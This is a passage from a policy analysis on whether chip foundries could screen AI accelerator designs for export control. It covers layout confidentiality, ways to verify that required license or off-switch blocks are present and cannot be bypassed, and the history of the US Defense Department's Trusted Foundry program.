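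A request for layouts would probably meet much stronger resistance than the questionnaire that the US Commerce Department sent to chip companies in 2021, during the chip shortage. The reported questions covered customers, sales, order backlogs and production capacity. One asked for each product's three largest customers and their shares of its sales, according to ITPro's *TSMC vows not to share sensitive customer data following US request*. A Taiwanese minister on TSMC's board told legislators that confidentiality agreements bound the company, the Taipei Times (2021) reported. TSMC's general counsel, Sylvia Fang, called customer trust a key element of its success, according to a Reuters report cited in Tom's Hardware's *TSMC Refuses To Disclose Clients' Data to the U.S. Govt*. TSMC eventually sent answers that it said contained no customer-specific data.

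The objection is weaker when the foundry does the analysis itself, because it already has the file. The customer still has to worry about what the foundry might learn and do with it. Samsung and Intel design their own processors and also make chips for others, so a customer may reasonably not want their engineers to reconstruct its chip. The objection is strongest when a government does the analysis, because it could pass the design to a domestic rival or to its military. A Chinese customer would be very unlikely to accept assurances from the US government, and a German one might hesitate too.

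Confidentiality also limits what a foundry can learn about its own customers. TechRepublic's *TSMC* reports that the company says it cannot tell from the design information it receives who designed a chip or where the chip will end up. It might learn more by searching earlier layouts, if the customers who own them allowed it.

### Ways to limit what the inspector learns

In the simplest arrangement, the foundry would run an agreed program on its own computers and report only "pass" or "ask the designer". The program would compare the highest TPP the chip could have with the threshold. Nobody outside the foundry would see the layout. But the foundry would be judging its own orders, and it loses revenue when a large one fails.

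An independent inspector could run the program instead. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that international inspectors evaluate chip designs and check that a few randomly selected finished chips match them. The proposal is for chips with built-in governance controls, but the same inspectors could examine a design's performance. They would have to be people who don't work for the customer's competitors or its government's rivals, and most people who can read an advanced layout have ties to the industry.

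Inspectors can do their work without taking anything away. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes how inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check the logs of their instruments on site, supervised by the facility's owner. It suggests a similar procedure for AI data centers, and limiting some analyses to a few bits of output. For chip layouts, this would mean running the inspection in a room at the foundry, on a computer with no outside connection, and releasing only a yes-or-no answer.

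It also mentions re-running the design software on the designer's source code to confirm that the code produces the layout. The inspector would then be able to read in the code what the chip is for. But design software does not always produce the same layout from the same code, and running it on a modern design can occupy 20,000 to 100,000 processor cores.

Hardware could limit what an inspector learns about a design. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes trusted execution environments, sealed areas of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. A regulator could use one to test an AI model without seeing the model or showing the developer the tests. An inspector could check a layout the same way, without seeing the design or revealing the recognition program to customers who might design around it.

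Cryptography might eventually remove the need to show anyone the design. A zero-knowledge proof convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing why. *Proving Circuit Functional Equivalence in Zero Knowledge* (Shen, Huang and Jin, 2026) applies this to the sale of circuit blocks. The seller connects its secret circuit and a public specification to the same inputs, then proves that no input makes their outputs differ. The buyer learns that the two match and roughly how many gates the secret circuit has.

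The method is far too slow for an accelerator. Shen and colleagues tested 37 small circuits without registers. A 4-bit multiplier took 53 seconds, a 5-bit one about 7 minutes and a 6-bit one 69 minutes, or 24 minutes with an optimization that reveals a little more information. If each added bit kept multiplying the time by eight to ten, an 8-bit multiplier would take three to five days without the optimization. The designer might need only one proof for 300,000 identical copies. However, the proof would not meet the needs of export control, because the regulator needs to know that a chip does not contain too many multipliers, and proving that would mean accounting for every part of the die.

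A foundry already holds the layout, so analyzing it there and restricting what information leaves the site is more practical for now. Reporting only pass or fail raises a fairness problem, because a customer whose chip fails cannot tell why. The customer would need a way to appeal, and could then decide how much of the design to reveal to win the appeal.

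## Checking that a required control block is present and cannot be bypassed

Some policy proposals would allow sales of powerful AI chips on condition that each one carries a control block, such as a location or license check. A foundry could know in advance what the block looks like, but finding it in the layout does not show that it works. A designer who wants to evade the condition can leave the block in place and make it useless.

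### What the proposals would put on a chip

The proposal closest to becoming law is the Chip Security Act, which Representative Bill Huizenga introduced in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 on 26 March 2026, according to The Lobby News' *Chip Security Act*. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia* reported in December 2026 that congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the annual defense package with few changes. Congress had not yet passed that package, but it had passed one every year for half a century.

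The bill would require chipmakers to track the location of advanced AI chips and tell the government if they suspect diversion, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. Chipmakers could estimate a chip's location with timed signals, or pings. A server in a known place sends the chip a random number, the chip signs it with a secret key and returns it, and the server times the reply. Light travels about 200 kilometers per millisecond in optical fiber, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip is at most 1,000 kilometers away.

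It is disputed whether chip tracking is feasible. In March 2026, the Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." According to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026), Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had privately said they could do the tracking. Nvidia put nothing in writing, but it has since said it will require some foreign cloud providers to use its tracking technology.

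The Chip Security Act might not change the layout of any chip. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the committee's text, under which the required "chip security mechanism" can be software, firmware or periodic audits of the buyer's premises. The Commerce Department would choose the mechanism and would have to require it within a year of enactment, using techniques feasible at that time, but a new chip takes longer than a year to design. The bill also cannot be read as requiring a kill switch or anything else that hinders the chip's functions, according to *The Chip Security Act*, a page by the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which supports the bill.

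Research proposals go further:

- **Usage licenses.** *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024) describes chips that stop working unless they hold an unused license from a regulator. It proposes to do this in firmware, the low-level software that runs the chip, and estimates that some existing chips could support it within a year.
- **Distributed off-switches.** *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (2025) would spread thousands of small security blocks across the die, each of which allows the circuits it guards to compute only under a valid license.
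- **Tamper-resistant guards.** *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) would put a separate "guarantee processor" and the AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure. The guard could verify claims about the chip's use or enforce rules on it.

The think tank CNAS (2024) pointed out in its proposal for on-chip governance that leading chips already have much of the necessary functionality. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious and describes enforcement built into hardware as largely theoretical. It considers the main objection to remote disablement to be political, since many states will not accept another government having the power to switch off their chips.

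None of these proposals gives the accelerator's foundry the job of checking the block. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) comes closest, but it would have outsiders oversee the factory that makes the guarantee processor. An international body or the member states would station staff there, and the manufacturing equipment could be locked so that making any other design required their authorization. A government that wanted foundries to check the control block themselves would need answers to four questions, each harder than the one before:

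1. Is the block there?
2. Is it unaltered?
3. Is it connected so that the chip cannot work without it?
4. Does the finished silicon match the layout that the foundry inspected?

Suppose a regulator requires a license block in every accelerator. The block checks the regulator's signature on each license, counts down the licensed hours and sets a wire called "deny" to 1 when those hours run out. A 1 on that wire is supposed to stop every core from starting new work.

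### Finding the block and comparing it with the original

The simplest way to make the block recognizable is to put the same hard macro, a finished block of layout, in every design. The foundry would store the approved geometry and give designers only an outline with the block's size, the layers it occupies and the positions of its connection points, called pins. The designer would place the outline, draw wires to the pins and submit the file. Before making masks, the foundry would replace the outline with the full geometry, as it already does for some licensed blocks.

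Under this arrangement, the foundry only has to check that the file contains the outline the required number of times. The designer never handles the inside of the block, so they have little opportunity to alter it.

A designer could still disable the block by drawing extra shapes over it, such as a short metal strip that joins two of its internal wires. So after inserting the block, the foundry should compare everything inside its outline, including any shapes the designer added, with the approved original. Layout software does this with an exclusive-or operation on each layer, which keeps only the areas that one version covers and the other does not, so nothing remains if the two are identical. If the approved wire is 20 nanometers wide and the submitted one is 22, the extra 2 nanometers remain.

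The same comparison works if the designer submits the full geometry instead of an outline. The foundry has to allow for a few legitimate differences, such as mirrored copies and the dummy metal it adds to keep layers even. The work depends on the size of the block and the number of copies, not the size of the chip, so even thousands of small blocks would be manageable.

A hard macro works for only one manufacturing process, however, so the regulator would need a version for each current and future process that foundries use to make accelerators. Designers would also have to fit their own circuits around a fixed rectangular block. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* acknowledges that thousands of extra blocks could complicate physical design, even though they would take up little area.

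The alternative is to publish the block as source code and let each designer produce the layout. Open designs already exist for a related kind of block, the root of trust, which is the circuitry on which a chip's other security features depend. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) recommends open-source roots of trust and notes that Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and AMD had agreed to integrate one called Caliptra. But if each designer synthesizes the block separately, its geometry will differ on every chip, so the foundry would have to extract the block's netlist and use an equivalence checker to prove that it behaves like the published code. This is practical for a small block made mostly of control logic, but it takes much more effort than comparing shapes.

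### Checking that the block controls anything

A chip can contain a perfect copy of the required block that does nothing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns that a root of trust could be a decoy that is not functionally part of the chip.

Take a single core. A wire called "request" is 1 when software wants to start a matrix operation, and a wire called "start" makes the operation begin. In an honest design, the core starts only if there is a request and the license block does not object:

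start = request AND (NOT deny)

A dishonest designer could connect "request" straight to "start" and leave "deny" unconnected. The license block would still match the original shape for shape. To catch this, a foundry can extract the netlist from the layout and trace the connections from the "deny" pin, which in this case reach no gates.

A more careful designer would connect the wire but add another signal, called z here, that can cancel it:

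start = request AND NOT (deny AND z)

While z is 1, this circuit behaves exactly like the honest one. When z is 0, "deny" has no effect. The designer could keep z at 1 until the chip's software writes a secret 64-bit number to a certain address. Nobody would find this by testing a finished chip, since trying all 2^64 numbers at a billion per second would take more than 580 years.

| Design | "Start" when request = 1, deny = 1, z = 0 | Does "deny" reach the core? | Does the design enforce the license? |
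|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | Yes | Yes |
| "Deny" leads nowhere | 1 | No | No |
| "Deny" can be canceled | 1 | Yes | No |

Formal verification can catch the bypass in the third design. A program tries to prove that a property holds for every possible input, rather than testing the chip on examples. Here the property is "whenever deny is 1, start is 0". The program turns the netlist into logical conditions and uses a solver to search for values that violate the property. The solver finds none for the honest design. For the third design, it returns request = 1, deny = 1 and z = 0, which an engineer can use to trace the bypass.

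### Choosing the right property

The proof shows only that the design satisfies the stated property, and a complete property is difficult to write. A chip without a valid license still has to power up, load its firmware and receive a new license, so the regulator has to list what an unlicensed chip may do. A designer may be able to turn one of those exceptions into a bypass. The property also has to cover every core, since a design that blocks 31 of its 32 cores would still give an unlicensed buyer some computing power.

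Designers usually link a chip's registers into chains so that, in test mode, a tester can load any value into them and read the results. Someone with access to test mode could therefore write a new number of licensed hours into the license block's counter. Either the property has to hold in test mode too, or the manufacturer has to disable test mode permanently before the chip leaves the factory.

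Information-flow checking reduces the need to name the right wire. The program gives each wire a second bit, a mark, which shows whether data from a chosen source can influence that wire. A NOT gate passes the mark along. An AND gate passes it only if its other input is 1 or is also marked, because an unmarked 0 forces the output to 0 whatever value the marked input has.

Suppose the program marks "request" and sets "deny" to 1. In the honest design, NOT deny is an unmarked 0, so the mark stops at the AND gate. In the third design with z at 0, the other input to that gate is 1, so the mark reaches "start" and the program reports a leak. On a real chip, the program could mark all the data that enters a core and check that none of it influences the core's output while the license is invalid. This would also catch a chip that inverts or otherwise disguises its results, which a check for correct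 answers would miss.

Marks can raise false alarms. A signal XORed with itself always gives 0, so the output reveals nothing about the signal, but the simplest tracking rules would still mark it. Tracking the marks also takes about four or five extra gates for every AND gate, so the program has to analyze a netlist several times the size of the original.

### How the work grows with the size of the chip

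Following wires takes little computing time, and doubling the size of the circuit roughly doubles that time. Proving a property can take far longer, because a chip's behavior depends on what its registers hold. A circuit with 10 one-bit registers has 2^10, or 1,024, possible states. A circuit with 300 has about 2 × 10^90, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. An accelerator has many millions of registers.

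Verification programs have two main ways to avoid listing the states. One is to copy the circuit's logic once for each of a fixed number of clock cycles and search for a violation within those cycles. This quickly finds bypasses that take only a few cycles to trigger. But if z turned to 0 only when a 32-bit counter ran out, the violation would come after about 4.3 billion cycles, and no solver could handle that many copies.

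The other way is induction. The program tries to prove that the property holds at the start, and that if it holds in one cycle, it also holds in the next. This covers any length of time with only a few copies of the circuit. However, the program may report a violation that starts from a state the chip can never reach. An engineer then has to find and prove a further property that rules the state out. This is a large part of why *Verifying International Agreements on AI* describes formal verification as labor-intensive and hard to apply to complex hardware, although it expects AI to reduce the cost.

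An Nvidia H100 has the equivalent of about 20 billion gates, so proving a property of the whole netlist at once is infeasible. A regulator could make the problem much smaller by specifying where the license block must act. If every matrix instruction has to pass through one small circuit in each core, the proof only has to cover that circuit. The foundry could then remove the circuit from its map of the netlist and check whether any other path still leads from the instruction memory to the multipliers, which only requires tracing wires. If all the cores are copies, the foundry has to do this for only one of them and check the wires that carry the "deny" signal to the rest.

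Distributed off-switches should be easier to check for the same reason. Each block guards only the circuits around it, so the foundry could prove a small property about one block and its surrounding circuits, then confirm that the pattern repeats across the die. A designer would also have to disable a large share of the blocks to recover much performance.

The foundry would still need the designer's help, since the extracted netlist does not label the wire that carries instructions. The designer could submit its own netlist with readable names, mark the relevant wires and supply the proof. The foundry would run the layout-versus-schematic check to confirm that the named netlist matches the layout, then rerun the proof, which usually takes much less work than finding it. The designer, which knows the design, would therefore do most of the work. The regulator would still have to check that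 the designer had marked the right wires.

A logic netlist also leaves out analog effects. Kaiyuan Yang and colleagues at the University of Michigan showed in 2016 that a tiny capacitor could collect charge each time a nearby wire switched and, once full, flip a register. A program that reads only gates would not detect this trigger. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* says that inspectors should confirm there are no such analog additions.

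### Comparing the silicon with the layout

The inspected layout might not be the one used to make the wafer. A foundry employee could change the file after the inspection, or someone could intercept it on the way to mask-making. An honest foundry can guard against much of this by computing a checksum of the inspected file and confirming the checksum before preparing the masks. A government that does not trust the foundry has to examine finished chips.

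In 2023 Endres Puschner and colleagues in Germany and Belgium tested how well changes can be found by comparing a chip with its design files. They had four chips from four process generations and the design files for each. They could not plant changes in finished chips, so one team member altered the design files instead, creating 40 small mismatches between files and silicon. The others did not know where the changes were. They prepared the chips with chemical and mechanical methods, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and used a program to compare the images with the files, cell by cell.

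According to Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips*, the program found 37 of the 40 changes, and the three it missed were all on the 28-nanometer chip. It also flagged about 500 unchanged cells out of more than 1.5 million.

*Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* reanalyzed the same images with a different method, which compares the positions of the vias, the small vertical connections inside each cell. The new method averages 50 examples of each type of cell to remove noise, then checks whether a given cell fits its label better than it fits any other type. The table covers the 24 changes that replaced one standard cell with another:

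| Process | Cells replaced | Missed by Puschner and colleagues | Their false alarms | Missed by the newer method | Its false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 6 | 0 | 136 | 0 | 30 |
| 65 nm | 6 | 0 | 6 | 0 | over 5,000 |
| 40 nm | 6 | 0 | 11 | 0 | 16 |
| 28 nm | 6 | 3 | 343 | 0 | 91 |

The original method succeeded in 37 of 40 cases overall, but it missed half of the replaced cells on the most advanced chip. The newer method found all of those cells but did badly at 65 nanometers because it misidentified bright spots in the images as vias. Its developers suggest using both methods together.

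They also found that some cells with different functions have identical via patterns, including five pairs in the 28-nanometer library, a problem that better software cannot solve. Nearly all of these pairs are opposites, such as an inverter, which flips a signal, and a buffer, which passes it on unchanged. To show what an attacker could do with them, the researchers altered the layout of a small open-source processor. They made the check that protects privileged functions always succeed by swapping two cells at 28 nanometers, or three at 65, without moving any wires. They did not manufacture the altered design.

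The license block would be vulnerable to the same trick. If someone replaced a buffer on the "deny" wire with an inverter that looks the same, the chip would run without a license and stop when it received one, so the owner would never install one. An electrical test would catch this, because the tester only has to let the license run out and see whether the chip still works. That test would miss a bypass that waits for a secret trigger, so a careful inspector also needs images.

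A regulator that issues a standard block can design it without the ambiguous cells. Excluding the nine cell types in the five identical pairs from the 28-nanometer processor increased its area by 0.013 percent and its power use by 0.022 percent.

It is unclear how far these results apply to current accelerators, which foundries make with three-dimensional transistors on processes at 7 nanometers and below. The cells in the 28-nanometer library looked more alike on average than those in the three older libraries, and the researchers expect the trend to continue, but they had only one library from that generation. Changes to doping, the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves, can also go unseen in ordinary images. Some microscopy reveals doping, but using it on a whole die would be costly.

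An inspector can save a lot of work by imaging only the control block and its connections. At one false alarm per 3,000 cells, a block with 100,000 cells would leave about 33 cells to check by hand, while a whole accelerator with 20 billion gates would leave millions. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* also suggests grinding several copies of a chip down to different layers at the same time, which is faster but uses more chips and equipment.

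*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* proposes extensive testing of about one in 1,000 finished devices, with detailed imaging of some of them. If a manufacturer slipped in 1,000 compromised devices, the chance of at least one being in the sample would be 1 − 0.999^1,000, or about 63 percent. With 10,000, it would be above 99.99 percent. Sampling matters most when someone tampers with a single batch, because a change to the masks affects every die made with them, and an inspector could find it by imaging the right part of one chip.

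*Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) lists two other ways to tie a chip to its design, which could supplement microscopy. One is logic locking, though this would hinder the foundry's own inspection. The other is a public record that tracks each chip through manufacture by a unique identity.

### What a layout cannot show

Even if the silicon matches an inspected layout exactly, the control may not work, because the chip's behavior also depends on information the manufacturer adds later.

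If the license check is a firmware routine, as in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*, the same die will enforce licenses with one firmware version and ignore them with another. The foundry can read some of the code, because the start-up code in a chip's permanent read-only memory is usually part of the layout. But most firmware is stored elsewhere, and the designer normally holds the key that signs updates, so it could sign a version without the check for a favored customer.

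The license block checks each license's signature against a stored public key. If the designer writes that key into the chip after manufacture, it can substitute its own key for the regulator's and issue itself unlimited licenses, and the layout will still pass every inspection. The regulator could prevent this by building its key into the geometry of the hard macro, but it then could not replace the key if someone stole the matching private key, unless the block also contained a spare.

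Manufacturers also change chips after production by burning fuses, tiny links that can be broken only once. They use fuses to switch off faulty cores, and many chips have an option to disable secure boot, the feature that blocks unauthorized firmware. A designer could ship a chip with its control block switched off in this way. The foundry may be able to notice, because manufacturers usually burn a chip's identity number into fuses during wafer testing, while the die is still at the factory (Cankaya, *TSMC most definitely has a golden record of all AI chips*). The foundry could read the security fuses at the same stage and again on packaged samples. But the designer can burn some fuses after the chips leave the factory, so the block itself should prevent anyone from burning a fuse that turns it off.

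A guard on a separate chip is not part of the accelerator's layout. The foundry that makes the accelerator cannot tell whether anyone will install the guard, unless the accelerator contains a circuit that does not work without it. That circuit would need the same checks as the license block.

Finally, the approved block may itself have a flaw, which would affect every chip that uses it. Comparing shapes proves that a chip contains the standard design, but not that the design is secure. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* calls the track record of hardware security features mixed at best. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential computing and root-of-trust technologies. Firmware updates can fix some flaws, but flaws in the circuit itself generally remain for the life of the chip. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

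## Trusted foundry programs

If a foundry checks for a control block on a regulator's behalf, the regulator has to trust the foundry not to change the chip afterwards. The US Defense Department has had a similar problem since the early 2000s, because it buys custom chips for weapons and intelligence systems from private companies. It responded by accrediting particular companies and sites, under what is still widely called the Trusted Foundry program.

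The program is meant to protect the Defense Department, as a customer, from a dishonest manufacturer that could add a hidden circuit or leak the design. Export screening addresses the opposite danger, a dishonest customer who could harm the public. Some of the program's methods work against both dangers, and its history shows how hard it is to supervise chip plants closely for twenty years.

### From one IBM contract to a list of accredited sites

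In 2003 Deputy Secretary of Defense Paul Wolfowitz called for a strategy to secure trusted chips for weapons, intelligence and communication systems, according to the Potomac Institute's *A Recent History of US Semiconductor Policy, 1980-2025* (2025). The Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) started the trusted foundry program the next year. Marie Mak, a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of Congress, told a House subcommittee that the NSA had set up a Trusted Access Program Office to manage a contract with IBM, the only US-based company that could meet the government's need for trusted advanced chips (*Trusted Defense Microelectronics*, 2015).

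In 2006 the Defense Department opened the program to companies with older technologies. The department's Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA) wrote criteria for accrediting them. By August 2014 it had accredited 63 suppliers besides IBM. Only 15 of these could fabricate chips, and the others did work that comes before or after fabrication.

DMEA accredits suppliers separately for design, mask-making, fabrication, further processing of wafers, packaging and testing, and it also accredits brokers. One chip can therefore pass through several accredited companies. Based on the program's list *Accredited Suppliers* (2016), a General Dynamics site in Minnesota could have designed a chip, a GlobalFoundries plant in Vermont could have made the masks and wafers, and a Harris site in Florida could have packaged the dies.

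Since 2012, a Defense Department instruction has required accredited suppliers for some purchases. In the systems it covers, any chip "custom-designed, custom-manufactured, or tailored" for a specific military use must come from an accredited supplier, according to DMEA's *Trusted Supplier Program*. The requirement does not apply to the ordinary commercial processors that defense contractors also buy.

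### What an accredited site has to do

DMEA defines trust as confidence in the people and processes that produce a chip. A trusted source has to keep an unbroken chain of custody, avoid foreseeable interruptions in supply, prevent tampering, and protect the chip from attempts to reverse-engineer it or learn what it does.

To win accreditation, a company needs security clearances for its facility and staff. GlobalFoundries also had to show that its plant in Malta, New York, had the security processes, equipment and oversight to receive and protect sensitive information, Semiconductor Digest reported.

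In slides for a defense-industry conference, Chesebrough describes documents that cover how a supplier acquires, transfers, handles and disposes of materials and components. Suppliers also log materials and personnel and keep the work under observation.

Such records allow a simple check on quantities. Suppose a foundry ships 25 wafers with 60 good dies on each. The packaging company then has to account for 1,500 dies, perhaps as 1,440 finished chips, 40 broken dies and 20 samples for testing. If the numbers do not add up, someone has to explain where the missing dies went. Investigators who later find a suspicious chip can also use the records to see who handled its batch.

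### What would carry over to export screening

Of the program's parts, the custody count would have helped most in the Sophgo case. If every company that handled the dies on their way to Huawei had been accredited and had kept matching records, investigators could have traced the dies at least as far as the first company that falsified its records. The 2025 foundry rule requires packaging companies to attest to transistor counts. A custody record would also show how many dies each company received and where it sent the finished packages.

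| Practice | In the defense program | In export screening |
|---|---|---|
| Vetting the parties | DMEA accredits suppliers and the staff hold clearances | Useful for packaging companies, brokers and anyone who inspects layouts |
| Custody records | Show that nobody swapped or altered a chip | Show how many dies went to whom, until someone falsifies a record |
| Sealed handling | Keeps thieves and saboteurs away | Keeps spare dies from disappearing and inspected files from changing |
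| Secrecy about the chip's function | Required | In conflict with inspection, which has to establish what the chip can do |
| Help from the customer | The customer wants the checks to succeed | The customer may want them to fail |

The last two rows are the difficult ones. A defense contractor can give an accredited foundry whatever the foundry needs to verify a chip, because both want the same result. A front company would provide as little as it could. It would also take possession of the dies at the end, so it would keep the later custody records itself unless an independent company did.

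Clearances would also be difficult to copy. The US government generally grants them only to US citizens, which rules out most of the staff at TSMC's plants in Taiwan. Taiwan's government could vet those employees under its own rules, but BIS would then have to accept another government's judgment.

However, a regulator that asked foundries to inspect designs would be in much the same position as the Defense Department. An order the size of Sophgo's gives a foundry a strong financial reason to overlook a problem. Vetting the few employees who inspect layouts and logging what they do with each file would be a much smaller task than accrediting a whole plant.

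### The sale of IBM's plants

The Defense Department's strategy covered the risks of malicious changes to a chip and leaks of information about it. Mak told the subcommittee that the strategy did not address the risk of depending on a single company. A Defense Science Board task force had warned in 2005 that the department had no overall vision of its future chip needs and dealt with supply problems only "as they arise."

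In October 2014 IBM announced that it would transfer its chip plants to GlobalFoundries, a US-based company with foreign owners, and the two completed the deal in July 2015. IBM had just begun a second ten-year agreement, which was due to run until 2023 but consisted of one-year options, according to a Potomac Institute study. The study found that the government had no plan for losing access to the chips IBM made. Mak testified that GAO, based on what defense and industry officials had described, saw no near-term alternative to IBM's former foundry services.

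The immediate loss was smaller than these warnings suggested. By January 2016, DMEA listed the former IBM plants in Vermont and New York under a GlobalFoundries company. GlobalFoundries later sold the New York plant, at East Fishkill, to the chipmaker onsemi, and DMEA accredited it under its new owner in October 2024, according to I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024).

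The department's access to advanced chips was a slower problem. GlobalFoundries gave up its 7-nanometer process in 2018, while the defense community still wanted trusted production on US soil beyond 14 nanometers, according to Semiconductor Engineering's *A Crisis in DoD's Trusted Foundry Program*. Congress had worried most about foreign ownership, but the new owner's commercial decision did more lasting damage to that access. Accreditation can establish that a supplier is careful and honest without obliging it to keep investing.

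### How much the program covers, and at what cost

The number of accredited suppliers has grown from 64 in 2014 to 83 on the list that Chen and Shen's *US DoD authorizes 83 domestic firms* reported in 2024, but it is a poor guide to how many chips the program covers. Mak gave no percentage, but industry officials had told GAO that they made minimal use of accredited suppliers other than IBM, which was one of the 64 in 2014, mainly because the others lacked the technology.

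Sources disagree about the most advanced process available. The National Academies' *Strategies to Enable Assured Access to Semiconductors for the Department of Defense* (2024) puts it at 90 nanometers around 2018. That is hard to reconcile with Semiconductor Engineering's account, which describes a complaint about the lack of anything more advanced than 14 nanometers. The picture is clearer from 2023, when DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' Malta plant, including its 12-nanometer process, at the Category 1A level, according to Electronics360's *GlobalFoundries becomes DoD trusted supplier* (2023). TSMC had started volume production at 3 nanometers a few months earlier.

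Groq's first chip, which GlobalFoundries made at 14 nanometers, suggests that a 12-nanometer process is good enough for some accelerators. But even the largest printable die would hold far fewer transistors at 12 nanometers than an Nvidia H100 has, so a defense agency could not have ordered a custom single-die chip of that class from GlobalFoundries' Malta plant.

Commercial foundries give the Defense Department little attention as a customer because it spends little by their standards. In 2023 it gave GlobalFoundries a ten-year contract with a ceiling of $3.1 billion and an initial award of $17.3 million (GlobalFoundries, 2023). If the department spent the full amount evenly, that would be $310 million a year, about a third of one percent of TSMC's 2024 revenue.

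The National Academies found that leading chip companies do not seek the Defense Department's business and sometimes avoid it. Companies recover the cost of a modern chip by selling millions of units, so even raising the department's orders from 10,000 units to 100,000 would not change this. According to the report, the program itself has also cut the department off from current technology and design blocks, because the accredited plants are not the ones that the advanced chip industry uses.

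The Defense Department could only offer foundries money for following its procedures, and it did not have enough to interest the leading companies. If BIS imposed similar procedures on foundries that make accelerators, it could threaten penalties, so they could not decline to take part. But if its rules required separate buildings or cleared staff for every advanced order, the cost would fall on a far larger volume of chips than in the defense programs.

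### Measuring the chip instead of vetting the factory

Because accreditation kept the department away from the best plants, it has been trying to move to an approach called Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance. The department would use ordinary commercial foundries and collect evidence that a chip is sound. This evidence could include electrical tests, records of how the foundry prepared the masks, and comparisons between the layout and images of finished dies, like those that Puschner and colleagues made.

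In the defense budget law for fiscal year 2020, Congress required the Defense Department to set standards for trusted supply chains and operational security. The National Academies reported in 2024 that the department was three years behind, partly because of the pandemic and partly because it had trouble developing and staffing the new process. In one Air Force project, engineers quickly designed a jam-resistant GPS chip, but the regulatory work to justify using US facilities took years.

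The report recommended that the department speed up the new system and then let program managers obtain chips without further review. It also recommended working with commercial design kits wherever possible and updating the 2012 instruction. DMEA's page, which uses the name the department adopted in 2025, the Department of War, still quotes the requirement to use accredited suppliers for custom chips, so measurement has not replaced accreditation.

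Some of the older approach is worth keeping because tests and images can reveal that someone altered a chip, but not that someone copied its layout and sent it abroad. Only controls on people and files protect against such leaks, which may matter as much as tampering when the chip is for a weapon.

An export-control regulator checking whether an accelerator contains an approved control block faces a problem very close to the defense one, because the regulator has a reference design and can measure finished dies against it. Such measurements are much less useful for an order like Sophgo's, where the question was whose chip it was.

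### Intel's RAMP-C and Secure Enclave

The department has also paid to give its contractors access to an advanced process. RAMP-C, short for Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial, began in 2021 and supported Intel's 18A process, which competes with TSMC's most advanced ones. Participants included Nvidia, Microsoft, IBM, Qualcomm, Boeing and Northrop Grumman. According to Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* (2026), the program paid for the participants' test chips so they could work with a design kit that Intel had not yet finished. Intel learned how potential customers rated the process on performance, power, area and cost.

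In July 2026 Intel announced that it had completed the program, which ended with prototypes of early defense products. Intel did not name any customer that had gone on to order chips in volume.

The follow-on program, Secure Enclave, is meant to provide production. Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, describes its aim as capacity to manufacture advanced chips for the military's particular needs. The program covers design, fabrication and packaging. Congress required the Secure Enclave award to come from CHIPS Act manufacturing funds, which is why Intel's commercial grant shrank from a proposed $8.5 billion to $7.86 billion.

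Public information about spending on Secure Enclave is indirect. In August 2025, the US government agreed to take shares in Intel in exchange for chip funding. About 159 million shares were set aside for Secure Enclave, and Intel releases them as the government pays for the work, up to a total of $3.2 billion. Kasanmascheff reports in *How Trump Used Chip Funding to Secure a U.S. Stake in Intel* that Intel released about 24 million of them in the first nine months of 2026. That is 15 percent of the pool, so if Intel releases shares in proportion to the payments, the government paid it roughly $480 million in that period. Work is clearly under way, but the figure doesn't show how much of it was manufacturing.

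The Commerce Department owns the shares and also contains BIS, the agency that would investigate a careless foundry. The agreement generally requires Commerce to vote as Intel's board recommends, which limits its influence over the company, but Commerce still has a financial interest in it.

On 18 November 2026 Intel's chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said that the company had signed its first outside customer for 18A. He did not name the customer, which will use a variant called 18A-P (Rojas 2026, *Intel signs first outside customer for its 18A chip process*). Intel's foundry business had earned $293 million from outside customers in the second quarter, about 5 percent of its revenue. Intel will need many more such customers if Secure Enclave is to avoid the fate of the IBM contract, because military orders alone could not keep an advanced process going.

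The department is trying to spread its orders over more foundries. In June 2026 DMEA invited offers, due on 27 July, for Rapid Assured Access, a set of contracts with a shared ceiling of $500 million (Jamison, 2026, *DMEA Issues Solicitation for Potential $500M Rapid Assured Access Contract Vehicle*). Bidders must already operate production-ready foundries in the continental United States. The contracts fix terms in advance, and the department can add companies later, which should make it less dependent on any one of them.

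### Similar programs

Few other governments appear to accredit chip plants in this way. Intel has suggested that allied governments could adopt its US programs as a model. The closest documented counterpart is IPC-1791, a standard in which the trade association IPC sets requirements for trusted makers of circuit boards, assembled boards and cable harnesses. It defines chain of custody and covers how long a certification lasts and changes of ownership or management, the issue that the IBM sale raised.

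A standard for circuit boards matters to export control because accelerators are usually mounted on boards after packaging. If custody records ended at the packaging company, they would not show which board or server a chip went into.

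## Which foundries would have to take part

A foundry can check only the chips it makes itself, and a designer that one foundry turns away can try another. For logic chips at 16/14 nanometers and below, which BIS presumes to be controlled, there are few others to try:

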